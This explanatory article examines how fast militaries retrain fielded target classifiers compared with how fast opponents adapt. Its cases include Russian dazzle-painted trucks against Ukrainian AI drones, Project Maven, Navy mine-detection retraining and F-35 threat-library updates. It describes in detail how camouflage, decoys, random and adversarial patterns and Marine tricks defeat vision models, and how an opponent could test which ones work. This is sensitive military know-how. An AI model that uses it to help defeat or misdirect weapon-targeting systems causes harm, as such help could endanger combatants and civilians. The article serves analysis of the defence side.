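# Retraining Speed and Adversary Adaptation in Fielded Military Classifiers

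## What does it mean to move last against a fielded classifier?

A military classifier is software that sorts sensor data into classes, for example by labeling part of a video image as a truck or matching a radar pulse to a known type of radar. Engineers build most modern classifiers with machine learning, giving a training program examples from which it learns to tell the classes apart. Once an army puts such a model into operational use, it is a fielded classifier, and the other side has good reason to alter what the sensor picks up. The model's owner can then collect examples of the alteration, retrain the model, test it and send out a corrected version, but by then the other side may have a new alteration ready.

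In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of Russian army trucks covered in black-and-white stripes, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a repost of a France 24 piece. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes heavy-duty Ural and KAMAZ trucks with paint over most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then stepping up drone strikes on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported. One of the drones in that campaign is the American-made Hornet. Its operator reportedly picks an object that the software may already have flagged, and the drone flies the attack by itself. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a Telegraph story, adds that the Hornet's makers trained its targeting on thousands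 of hours of video of Russian equipment, and that the monitoring group Tochnyi had located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

The bloggers said the stripes were meant to confuse the guidance of such drones, and outside experts mostly agreed. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the Royal Navy put on ships from 1917, which was meant to throw off a submariner's estimate of a ship's speed and heading. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, reports an objection from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that machine vision does not depend on those estimates. The naval record is therefore poor evidence of whether the stripes work against drones.

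Later coverage kept repeating an account of the contest that Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gave RFE/RL. He said that a person easily spots the disguise but the classifier does not, so its developers have to retrain it on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians can then change the paint, "and the cycle starts again." RFE/RL thought this might already be happening, because recent pictures showed a truck in a swirling black-and-white scheme unlike the zebra stripes. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-innovation programme, told the broadcaster that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but he would not comment on specifics.

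The swirl is weaker evidence of a cycle than it looks. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* dates the RFE/RL story to 4 June, but on 2 June LB.ua's *Росіяни маскують вантажівки засліплюючим камуфляжем щоб обдурити системи машинного зору* (2026) was quoting a TWZ article that showed both patterns side by side. Two designs that surface within days of each other look more like parallel experiments by different workshops than a response to a retrained model, so the photographs document one side's first move, perhaps in two versions.

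It is also uncertain how much the paint matters. A thermal camera registers heat, and stripes do little to hide a warm engine. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that dazzle would offer very little protection if thermal imaging is the main means of detection. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute was more careful, since the paint might itself lower the heat signature or be combined with thermal camouflage. A second doubt concerns the human operator. Brave1 maintains that a person authorises every strike, and a person will recognise a striped truck as a truck. This doubt is weaker than the first. TWZ pointed out that the paint presumably targets the search phase, before anyone has looked closely, and RFE/RL noted that one operator might oversee several Hornets at once. If the software never flags the truck, the operator may never be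 asked to authorise a strike.

One of the Russian bloggers who published the pictures thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but added that only combat would tell. In Gazzetta.gr's *Το καμουφλάζ «ζέβρα» της Ρωσίας*, the Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk promised to keep burning the vehicles however the Russians paint them, which a commander would say whether or not the paint worked. None of this is measurement. RFE/RL, TWZ, France 24 and Khomenko all report expert opinion, but none gives a detection rate with and without the paint, or a count of striped trucks hit and missed. Ukrainian developers could run that comparison, but if they have, Brave1 was not going to describe it to a journalist.

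### Why an unfamiliar pattern can work

There is little dispute about how a classifier learns. Developers feed the algorithm a very large number of labelled images, and it forms its own connections between image features and labels, as Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The features can be colours, textures, patterns or gradients, where light turns to dark. For Russian vehicles, forest-green paint and the letter Z would be obvious features.

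This procedure doesn't require the model to rely on the parts a person would consider essential to a truck, such as the cab, the axles and the load bed. If nearly every truck in the training set is green, the model will probably end up using the color, because it is easy to detect and reliable. Stripes remove that cue and add many strong edges unrelated to the vehicle's outline. The model still returns a score for "truck", but the score may now fall below the threshold at which the software flags a target.

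Humphreys says the paint pushes the vehicle "out of distribution", meaning that it is unlike the examples on which the developers trained the model, so the output is unreliable. An unreliable model can give an object the wrong label instead of failing to detect it. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in The Economist, describes a plastic turtle from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a computer classified as a rifle. Researchers had designed the pattern on its shell to exploit the quirks of machine vision. A workshop with two tins of paint needs no such design work, because it only has to produce something that was missing from the training data, but it cannot tell in advance whether the result will work.

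Russia had tried something similar on aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite pictures showed bombers parked with old tyres across their wings, and TWZ guessed that the tyres were there to confuse missiles and drones that match sensor images against stored ones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an unclassified example of the problem, saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Her remark is stronger evidence than outside commentary because Central Command uses such models. But she was speaking of computer vision in general and gave no figure for the tyres' effect on the Ukrainian weapons they were supposed to stop.

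Developers could try to make a model less specific, but they would want to do so only to a degree. De Cubber gives the example of a classifier that learns to find military buses, which its owner would not want to generalise to school buses. Similarly, a model that recognises a truck under any paint has looser criteria, so it also mistakes some civilian vehicles for military ones.

Developers can retrain the model on labelled pictures of striped trucks so that it also connects stripes with "truck", but this does not teach it that paint is irrelevant. A spiral or a chequerboard may be as unfamiliar to the new model as the stripes were to the old one. TWZ called it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless series of patterns, and Humphreys's cycle depends on the answer. If training on stripes and swirls also covers the next ten designs, the cycle slows down and perhaps stops. If each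 design needs its own thousands of images, the painters can keep the cycle going cheaply. Moore feared the second outcome, in which programmers would spend inordinate time on computer vision and gain little once a new pattern appeared.

Once the model is corrected, the old paint could also leave a truck worse off than a plain one. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped KAMAZ, so developers could train the model to look for the stripes, as TWZ suggested. Marijan sees a risk for the Ukrainians, because a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may start to flag a logo on a civilian van or a print on a building.

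The supply of training images also depends on the opponent. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University expects Ukraine to be able to update its algorithms once it has seen enough of the painted trucks, and The Economist's article makes the same argument about stripes that become common. Painting three thousand trucks instead of three would protect many more of them, but it would also give Ukraine the images it needs for retraining.

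Paint hides a real target, whereas a decoy makes a classifier detect a target where there is none. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported that in November 2026 Russian troops set up false firing positions along roads there, with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns on pickup trucks. The pro-war Telegram channel that was the source for The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026) conceded that it was hard to say how well they worked. A mannequin succeeds by being in distribution, which means it has to resemble the examples of soldiers closely enough to get the same label. Retraining against it requires finding a difference between mannequins and soldiers that is still detectable in drone video.

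### Defender and opponent, leader and follower

The defender is the side that owns the classifier and has to keep it working. The opponent is the side that tries to make it fail, and a countermeasure is any change the opponent makes that lowers the classifier's performance. These terms describe each side's relation to the classifier, regardless of which side is shooting. In the case of the trucks, Ukraine is the defender even though its drones are attacking, because it is protecting its software's ability to recognise a truck. Russia is the opponent even though its drivers are only trying to reach their destination.

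Game theory also names players by the order in which they choose. The leader commits first, and the follower sees that choice before responding. Leading can be an advantage, because a company that builds an enormous factory may scare rivals out of the market before they have spent anything. But leading is a handicap when one player is trying to match the other's choice and the other is trying to avoid a match.

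Suppose there are only two paint schemes, green and striped, and a model can cover only one. The developers win if the model covers the scheme on the truck. If the painters commit first and the developers see the truck, the developers train for that scheme and win every time. The painters win every time if they instead choose after finding out which scheme the model covers. If neither side can see the other's choice, each does best to choose at random, and each wins half the time. Moving last is therefore an advantage only because the second side knows what the first chose and the first cannot change it.

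On a real road, the leader can change its move after the follower responds, which leaves the follower with a choice that the other side has seen. Because the roles keep swapping, formal models of such contests have to include delay. The two sides also have unequal information. The paint is public almost at once, and LB.ua names Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, among those who circulated the photographs. Russian units cannot see the model and can only infer its weaknesses from which trucks come back.

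### Three meanings of moving last

"Moving last" can mean making the latest change. People usually follow such a contest this way, from one new photograph to the next, but it is nearly useless for judging the contest, because who made the latest change depends on the day one checks. It can also be hard to say what counts as a change. In August 2026 Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a centre that studies the occupation, noticed that Russian military trucks were changing from blue to orange. He could not say, in TSN's *Россияне начали красить военные грузовики в другой цвет*, whether the Russians were trying to confuse AI or had run out of blue paint.

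Moving last can also mean knowing the other side's latest change when making one's own. This is the follower's advantage from the two-scheme game, and it helps only a side that can act on it in time. Ukrainian developers may learn of a new pattern the day it appears on Telegram but still lack the thousands of images that Humphreys thinks they need.

Moving last can also mean holding the advantage most of the time. This is the sense that matters to a drone unit or a truck driver, and the one used from here on. Measuring it requires two intervals. The update delay runs from the first use of a countermeasure until a corrected model reaches the units that need it, not just until the developer finishes the model. The adaptation delay runs from the fielding of that corrected model until the opponent is using the next working countermeasure. The exposed share is the fraction of time that a working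 countermeasure is in use against the fielded model.

If the two delays stay the same from round to round, the arithmetic is short. Each round lasts for one update delay, U, plus one adaptation delay, A, and the classifier is exposed during U:

exposed share = U / (U + A)

In an invented example, a defender who takes 30 days to update after each adaptation by an opponent, who in turn takes 10 days to adapt to each update, is exposed for three quarters of the time. If the two delays are swapped, the share drops to one quarter. Both sides make the same number of changes in each case, so counting new paint schemes and software releases would not distinguish the two. The share depends on the ratio of the delays rather than their absolute length, so 3 days against 1 gives the same three quarters as 30 against 10. To hold the advantage for more than half the time, the defender needs an update delay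 shorter than the opponent's adaptation delay.

The measure tracks time and ignores scale, so a pattern on three trucks counts as much as one on three thousand. It also depends on whether the pattern is working. If Ukrainian drones find trucks mainly by their heat, the stripes never started a round, and the exposed share from paint is zero however many trucks are striped.

In July 2026 a Brave1 spokesperson told The Economist that the Russians were adapting and that Ukraine was adapting faster. As a claim about exposed share, this means that U is smaller than A. It may be true, but checking it would require knowing when a pattern first defeated the fielded model, when the correction reached the drone units, and when the next pattern worked. For the striped trucks, the public record contains only an approximate date for when the paint first appeared.

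## How long does a defender take to update a fielded model?

The update delay begins when a countermeasure first works, usually before the defender knows about it. The defender then has to notice the failure, retrieve sensor recordings from the field, label them, train a new model, test it and get it approved for use. After that, the new model still has to reach the devices, and enough units have to install it for the correction to matter. The documented cases suggest that training is rarely the step that holds up an update.

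### Noticing the failure and collecting examples

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms. An analyst who sees the software draw a box marked "person" around a palm tree knows at once that it is wrong. When the software misses a target, it marks nothing, and the operator sees an ordinary stretch of road. The defender learns of the miss only from a second source, such as another sensor, an intelligence report or someone who reviews the recording afterwards.

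The American F-35 fighter had this problem in 2022. Its electronic-warfare system identifies radars and other emitters by comparing their signals with signatures stored in a threat library. Defense News (2023) interviewed members of a Utah fighter wing that sent twelve F-35s to Germany that February to collect emissions from air defences along NATO's eastern edge. Colonel Craig Andrle, the wing's commander, said his jet did not identify an SA-20, NATO's name for a version of the Russian-made S-300 missile system, although he knew what it was and intelligence staff also reported an SA-20 there. The jet marked it as an unidentified object. Andrle thought the system was "potentially" in a war reserve mode, a way of transmitting that its owner keeps hidden in peacetime. Personnel then updated the data and reloaded it into the aircraft, which could identify the system from then on.

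This failure was easy to notice because the jet reported an unknown object instead of nothing, and because intelligence staff already knew about the site. A camera model that scores a striped truck just below its threshold reports nothing, so its owner gets no such prompt. The case is good evidence that the US Air Force can complete the update cycle, but Defense News does not report how much time passed between the missed identification and the corrected file.

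After someone notices a failure, the developers need recordings of it. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, one of its managers, told a conference in May 2018 that analysts had a button on their screens labelled "train AI". Pressing it saved the video frames on either side of the mistake, C4ISRNET reported. Staff moved those frames out of the theatre, relabelled them and passed them to the developer, who retrained the model and sent it back. Floyd said the team had expected this to take a long time, but it took "a day or so or even less."

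Accounts of Maven's first deployment differ slightly. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported six refinements in about eight days in the Middle East, while Floyd reported six in five days in Africa Command. On these figures, a new version went out every 20 to 32 hours on average. In just over a week, the share of people, cars and buildings that the software identified correctly rose from about 60 to about 80 per cent.

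These are the fastest American retraining figures on record, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The team was adapting the model to a new location, which Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that were missing from the training video. Nobody there was altering vehicles to fool the software. The model ran on the ground computers that received the video, not on the drones, so the team had to update only a few machines. An analyst looked at every box the software drew, so a bad version took up some of the analyst's attention but did little other harm. Neither Floyd nor Shanahan described a formal test between retraining and redeployment.

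Developers of attack drones have a harder time getting data back. The aircraft usually does not return, so they have only what the operator's station recorded over the video link, and jamming may have corrupted that. Data from reusable robots can also fail to reach developers. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article by West, Keene and colleagues in the Australian Army's journal, describes machines that record enormous volumes of video and sensor logs. In most cases, according to the article, nobody stores this material in a usable format or connects it to a retraining pipeline. It attributes this to security classification, limited bandwidth and systems that do not share data.

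People have to label the images, and Floyd said some of Maven's best labellers were airmen who had three or four months to fill while they waited for orders or security clearances. They can label trucks, which anyone can recognise in a picture. An older model can draft labels for people to correct, which saves a great deal of time on ordinary images. This helps least with a new countermeasure, because the older model fails on those images.

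Ukraine and Russia have both set up shared stores of combat footage for training models. In September 2026, the British Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Avengers AI Labs, Ukraine's platform for training battlefield-drone software. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, along with sensor data on millions of detections of tanks, infantry, Shahed drones and other objects. Most of the data comes from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. The ministry invited up to a dozen British firms to propose uses for the platform. They will work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. British officials said this was the first time Ukraine had opened the data to an outside government, although The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield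 data to allies to train AI models* had reported earlier in the year on a Ukrainian platform offering constantly updated datasets to allies and companies.

On 12 October 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced a similar service. According to the ministry, developers can now use processed video from first-person-view drones and other unmanned aircraft, and more than 40 organisations have joined. These claims are reported in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, which cites only the ministry.

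Access to data does not show how quickly a developer can field an updated model. An archive of 5 million frames gives developers a good general model of trucks and tanks, but it won't include a paint scheme that appeared last week until someone has recorded and labelled examples. Ukraine's defence ministry also anonymises the material and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. A British firm that relies on the platform adds that delay to its own update time. An opponent could also plant misleading examples in a shared store. Neither announcement includes a figure for how long it takes to get a corrected model onto a drone after a new camouflage appears.

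### What faster computers can shorten

Adjusting an existing model can be very quick. Adding a new type of vehicle to a ready-made image detector may take minutes on a modern graphics processor. Training a large model from scratch can take weeks, but a defender who only needs to cover a new paint scheme has no reason to do that.

An invented example shows how little the processor may matter. It splits the 30 days from the earlier example of a slow defender among the steps of an update. Testing takes five days, of which one is computing time and four are people's time.

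| Step | Days | Days with computing ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | 6 | 6 |
| Recovering sensor data | 3 | 3 |
| Labelling | 4 | 4 |
| Training | 2 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 5 | 4.1 |
| Approval | 4 | 4 |
| Transmission to devices | 1 | 1 |
| Installation across the force | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **30** | **27.3** |

Against an opponent who needs 10 days to adapt, the faster computers reduce the exposed share from 75 to 73 per cent. Even if computing took no time, an update would still take 27 days. To update in under 10 days, the defender would have to change how people notice failures, move data, and approve and install models.

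The numbers will differ for every force, and some steps can overlap. For instance, testers can prepare old test images while labellers work on new ones. But faster computing does not shorten the wait for a person, an aircraft or a signature.

### The US Navy's cut from six months to a few days

The best-known reduction in update time comes from underwater drones that search for mines. Beck and Plumb (2025) give the Pentagon's own account in *DIU and CDAO*. Douglas Beck then directed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, and Radha Plumb was the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. They write that the drones raised false alarms when the Navy moved them between locations. A commercial developer would have updated the training set, then retrained, retested and redeployed the model. In the Pentagon, where separate organisations run separate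 secure networks, the same process "required physically flying hard drives around" and took six months.

Under Project AMMO, DIU and the Navy brought in commercial software to track, retrain and redeploy models, and tried it at an Integrated Battle Problem exercise in autumn 2023. According to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, the time for a model update fell by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days (five or six, by that percentage).

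Most of the time saved seems to have come from logistics. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the Navy could now send models to the drones remotely when they surfaced, instead of taking the drones out of the water. *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by Domino Data Lab, the project's main software vendor, says the Navy had previously tied updates of the recognition software to the drones' hardware maintenance. A corrected model could be ready long before the next maintenance date, and separating the two schedules removed that wait without any improvement in machine learning.

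It is less clear what the "few days" measured. Beck and Plumb write of the time to update models, whereas Ksiazek told Bloomberg that deploying them used to take six months and now took less than a week. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* lists separate reductions for deployment, from six months to six days, and retraining, from twelve months to six days. A nearly identical text in Defense and Munitions gives two weeks instead of six days for both. If retraining and deployment happen one after the other, Domino's newer figures add up to 12 days. If they overlap, or if Domino counted the same six days twice, the total is shorter. Domino does not explain which of these applies.

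It is also uncertain whether the days include testing. The old six months presumably included some, because Beck and Plumb mention retesting when they list what a commercial developer would do, and they call the Pentagon's slow version "that process". They do not describe any tests that the Navy ran during the faster cycle. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager whom Domino quotes, said that during the exercise personnel collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider set of threats and sent updated models back to the operator, but he did not mention testing. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force used the system, said they had updated at operational speed while "remaining confident in their performance." This suggests that someone checked the models, but not how thoroughly.

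An exercise also leaves out the beginning of the update delay, because people are prepared for the update and know roughly when the new objects will appear. Real crews might need weeks to work out that their software was missing a new type of mine. The six days therefore cover the middle and end of the pipeline. Bloomberg noted that sailors in the programme still reviewed the images.

In the spring of 2026, during the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the work. In Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), the company's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year." A Navy spokesman did not immediately comment. Robinson was selling the product and describing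 a hypothetical transfer, so his remark is weaker evidence than the 2023 exercise, though the size of the contract suggests that the Navy was satisfied.

According to Domino, a Navy strategy signed in July 2026 introduced a broader measure called "Mean Time to Effect", the time from raw sensor data to an operational effect, with the aim of keeping it lower than an adversary's. This measure is closer to the update delay than retraining time is, because it includes approval and delivery. But it starts only once the data exist, so it excludes the time when a countermeasure is working and nobody has noticed.

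### The three-hour goal for threat libraries

Electronic-warfare units have a longer history of updating under pressure, because an opponent can change a radar's signal through software. The US Air Force stores its threat libraries in mission data files, which are used to program an aircraft's jamming equipment and help it tell friend from foe by electromagnetic signature. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, formed in 2021, rewrites those files. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, the wing's commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, said that the service had historically updated them "maybe annually or semi-annually." His predecessor, Colonel Josh Koslov, spoke of a quarterly schedule for F-15s and B-52s.

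In September 2023 Koslov told reporters that the wing's "moonshot" was three hours. Breaking Defense (2023) described the steps that would have to fit in that time. A front-line unit transmits its recordings to the wing, where specialists and software analyse them and work out how to retune existing systems. The wing then produces new mission data in different formats for different equipment. An aircraft still has to receive and load the file.

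Analysis is the step least likely to fit in the time allowed. A trainee can label a striped truck, but an unknown waveform has no obvious label. C4ISRNET (2023) quotes Koslov as saying that the wing, working with engineers and intelligence staff, took "a little bit" to "crack the code" of some threats. They have to establish what the emitter is, what it is doing and whether a proposed jamming signal would affect it. Software can search for similar signals in seconds, but if it finds none, somebody has to analyze the new one.

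Transmission is another weak point. At an exercise called Rapid Raven, the wing practised reprogramming mission data while organisers kept changing the signals that flying units reported. Commander Alexander Sandroni, deputy commander of one of the squadrons, told Air Combat Command that his people knew how much data capacity they needed and could reasonably estimate how much they would have, but that "those two do not match up." The shortage would probably be worse in a war against an opponent who jams communications.

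Official statements about whether the wing has met its three-hour goal are hard to reconcile. In June 2024 Breaking Defense reported Koslov's claim that the wing was meeting the goal, based on its first internal exercise. Air Combat Command describes Rapid Raven as focused on command and control, and quotes Koslov saying that the wing must be able to do its job in less than three hours to beat China. Three months after the Breaking Defense report, DefenseScoop (2024) wrote that Fenner, the new commander, wanted fixes to reach operational forces within three hours of a problem's discovery. He probably would not have made this his aim if the wing were already doing it routinely. Most likely, the wing rehearsed a fast cycle and perhaps completed one under exercise conditions.

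Fenner also measures response time from discovery. If a hostile radar uses a new mode for a week before anyone recognises it as hostile, and the response then takes three hours, the full update delay is a week and three hours.

How long an F-35 squadron waits for an update can depend on what needs changing. Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* reports that a new system could let the jet receive threat-library changes within hours of detecting a new signal, instead of days or weeks. That works if the fix fits in the mission data. If the new signal requires different processing, developers have to change the aircraft's own software, which takes much longer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*, Pentagon testers found that F-35 software releases planned for every year were taking 18 months. An opponent therefore gains far more time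 by finding a signal that no library entry can describe than by using one that can simply be added to the library.

A threat library is easier to check after an update than a retrained image model, because an engineer can usually add or correct one entry without changing the others. The change can still cause problems, for example if a new signature is drawn so loosely that it overlaps with a friendly radar's, but the engineer knows which entries to check. Retraining an image model changes the parameters behind every answer, so the whole model needs checking.

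Even library updates need test equipment, and an older report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found that the laboratory that programs the F-35's mission data still lacked adequate equipment to test it fully under realistic, stressing conditions. The Air Force has tried to speed up updates partly by deciding how much checking each change needs. Air Combat Command's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a method, built around a "Mission Data Risk Matrix", that is meant to allow faster changes than the service's standard process.

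### What a regression test checks

A regression test checks whether a change to a system has broken anything the previous version could do. For a classifier, testers run the old and new models on a fixed set of labelled images that they never use for training, and compare the results class by class. Beck and Plumb write that the Pentagon expects vendors to deliver evaluation datasets for this purpose along with their models.

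Testers need this comparison because training on new examples can erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To fit the new images, training adjusts the same internal numbers that store what the model learned earlier about plain green trucks, buses and tractors. If the new batch contains only striped trucks, training doesn't penalise changes that make the model worse at classifying the rest. Developers can usually reduce the forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training set, but they need to have kept those examples and have to guess which ones matter.

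Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of plain trucks but only 40 per cent of striped ones, and wrongly flags 2 in every 1,000 civilian vans. After retraining, it finds 88 per cent of plain trucks and 85 per cent of striped ones, but wrongly flags 6 in every 1,000 vans. On a road used by 10,000 vans, the number marked as targets would rise from 20 to 60. A single average over all the trucks would look excellent and would not include this increase, so only a test that reports the vans separately will reveal it.

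The rarer and more serious the error, the more test images it takes to rule out. If a model wrongly flags a share *p* of civilian vehicles, the chance that it makes no mistake on *n* independent examples is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives an *n* of roughly 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that the model flags fewer than 1 van in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 vans without an error. Thousands of frames of the same van from one video would not be enough, because they are nearly identical. Testers who want the same assurance separately for snow, dusk and a thermal camera need another 3,000 vans for each.

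A computer can run those images in minutes, so collecting them takes most of the time. The defender may already have a suitable set for old skills, in which case it can finish that part of the regression test the same afternoon. For the new countermeasure, it has only the few images it has just recovered, and it cannot train on any that it sets aside for testing. Flying the drone against painted vehicles on a range produces better evidence but takes days or weeks to arrange.

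The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires changes made after initial operational testing to be verified and tested again, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. It calls for regression tests of the software, with automated tools where feasible. It sets no deadline, so how long the retest takes depends on the programme's test data, staff and equipment. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not to tools that only help an analyst search video, as Maven's did in 2017. This may be part of why Maven could send out six versions in a week.

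### How much testing to give up

While an update is being tested, the old model stays in use and the countermeasure keeps working. West and colleagues write that when Australian units find a fault in a model, they usually cannot change it without triggering a multi-stage certification, and that no standing process exists for limited changes in the field. They want the Australian forces to be able to generate, check and deploy an update within 24 to 72 hours.

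The article proposes keeping testing but moving much of the approval earlier. Authorities would decide in advance which kinds of model, which inputs and which settings a unit may change. Specialists near the front would test an update in a simulated copy of the system and could release it if it stayed within those limits. The article cites as a precedent Australia's electronic-warfare support unit, which already issues new mission data files to deployed aircraft.

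The precedent is only partly convincing, since retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. A rule that permits "an updated detector of the same type" limits the form of the software but does little to limit its behaviour. Advance approval would have to require minimum results on a regression test, and someone would have to decide beforehand how many extra false alarms on civilian vans are acceptable in return for finding more trucks.

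West and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2022 in which Russian camouflage and decoys confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers and remote volunteers reportedly retrained the model on fresh images and issued a patch within days. The article names no unit or drone and gives no detection rates, so the episode is weak evidence of how fast such an update can be. West and colleagues use it mainly to warn that units that arrange their own patches may skip quality checks and end up with incompatible versions of the software.

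In the paper's other, more familiar example, American Marines in a training exercise got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. The paper confidently claims that these tricks would have failed on later days if the developers had retrained the model on the first day's recordings. That is plausible if the Marines had repeated the same tricks, but less so if they had tried new ones. The retrained model might also have started to report every moving box as a soldier.

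The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets a target for the latest models from commercial AI vendors to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. This target does not govern how soon a drone unit gets a corrected truck detector after the enemy repaints its trucks.

Shortening tests helps a defender more when the rest of its update process is fast. In the 30-day example, reducing testing from five days to one lowers the exposed share from 75 to 72 per cent against an opponent who adapts in 10 days. For a defender who needs six days in all, four of them for testing, reducing testing to one day lowers the share from 38 to 23 per cent. The slow defender would be taking a safety risk for little benefit, and should first reduce the delays caused by hard drives and maintenance schedules. The fast defender has to weigh the safety risk against a much larger reduction in exposure.

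The other risk in that choice is a wrongful engagement, in which the weapon attacks a civilian vehicle or a friendly unit because the new model has mislabelled it. Unlike a missed truck, which may be found the next day, a strike on a bus cannot be undone. The error may also take longer to discover. Drone crews will complain about a model that no longer finds trucks, but an explosion after a false identification may leave little to review. The operator who authorises each strike should catch many of these mistakes, but will catch fewer when supervising several drones at once or after coming to trust the software.

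A defender could release a lightly tested version first to the analysts who search recorded video, where an error wastes a few seconds, and keep the old version on attack drones until the full regression test is complete. It could also send the new version to one unit before the others and keep the previous file ready to reinstall. These precautions would leave the attack drones on the old version for longer, and a working countermeasure does the most damage there.

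## How does an opponent find a countermeasure, and how fast can it spread?

An opponent can alter a vehicle quickly, but finding out whether the change helped can take longer than the defender needs to retrain, test and distribute a model. A workshop can paint a truck in an afternoon, and nobody has to certify the result before the truck goes back on the road. However, the opponent usually cannot see the model, so its people have to suspect that software is picking out their vehicles, guess which features it uses, try a change, find out whether the change helped, and get other units to copy it.

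The adaptation delay ends as soon as a working countermeasure is in use, even if nobody knows yet that it works. A workshop that happens to paint a pattern that works can therefore start a new round within days of the defender fielding a corrected model. But if the opponent does not know which pattern works, it may leave the effective one on only a few trucks, paint over it, or give the whole fleet a useless one.

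### Suspecting a classifier and guessing what it uses

An opponent can usually find some clues that a drone carries recognition software. If the drone keeps following a truck after jamming has cut its radio link, something on board is steering it. Wreckage may contain a more powerful processor than an autopilot needs. Press reports, like those about the Hornet's training, also help. But the opponent can't learn from these clues how the model distinguishes a truck from everything else on the road.

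*Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Todd Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory in Texas, uses "brittleness" for the tendency of vision models to rely on very specific features. A model that recognizes Russian trucks might depend more on the outline of the load bed or the shadow underneath than on the features a person would reasonably guess, such as green paint and the letter Z. In that case, painting over the Z would achieve little.

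A change can also work without a correct guess. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) digitally added random patterns to overhead photographs of cars as a control. The patterns lowered the detector's confidence that a car was present by 22 to 51 per cent on average. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) ran a similar digital test. Random patterns cut the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed cars and false detections, from 56 per cent to between 20 and 40. Both teams used an older detector, and the results may differ for a real truck seen through a drone's camera. Still, they suggest that a workshop choosing patterns at random has a fair chance of impairing the model's performance somewhat.

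Many workshops trying different patterns have a better chance still of finding a countermeasure. If each new design has a 10 per cent chance of working, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 designs will work. The opponent then has to find out which designs work.

### The feedback problem

A striped truck's survival doesn't show whether its paint fooled the drone software. The truck may never have come near a drone. If a drone did film it, the software may have missed it or mislabeled it. The software may also have flagged it correctly, but the operator chose another target or the drone attacked and missed. Losses are just as ambiguous because people still fly battlefield drones remotely, as the Radionavigation Laboratory notes. A striped truck may have been destroyed because the paint failed to fool the software or because the operator spotted it.

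One way around this is to ignore the reasons and count. Suppose that, per journey, drones hit 30 per cent of plain trucks on a route and 20 per cent of painted ones. The opponent doesn't know these rates and wants to find out whether the paint helps. The usual tool is a two-sided two-proportion z-test, which compares the difference between two observed rates with the difference that chance alone would often produce. By convention, the test should wrongly report an effect in no more than 5 per cent of trials when the paint does nothing, and should detect the real effect in 80 per cent of trials. The number of journeys needed in each group is then approximately

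n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

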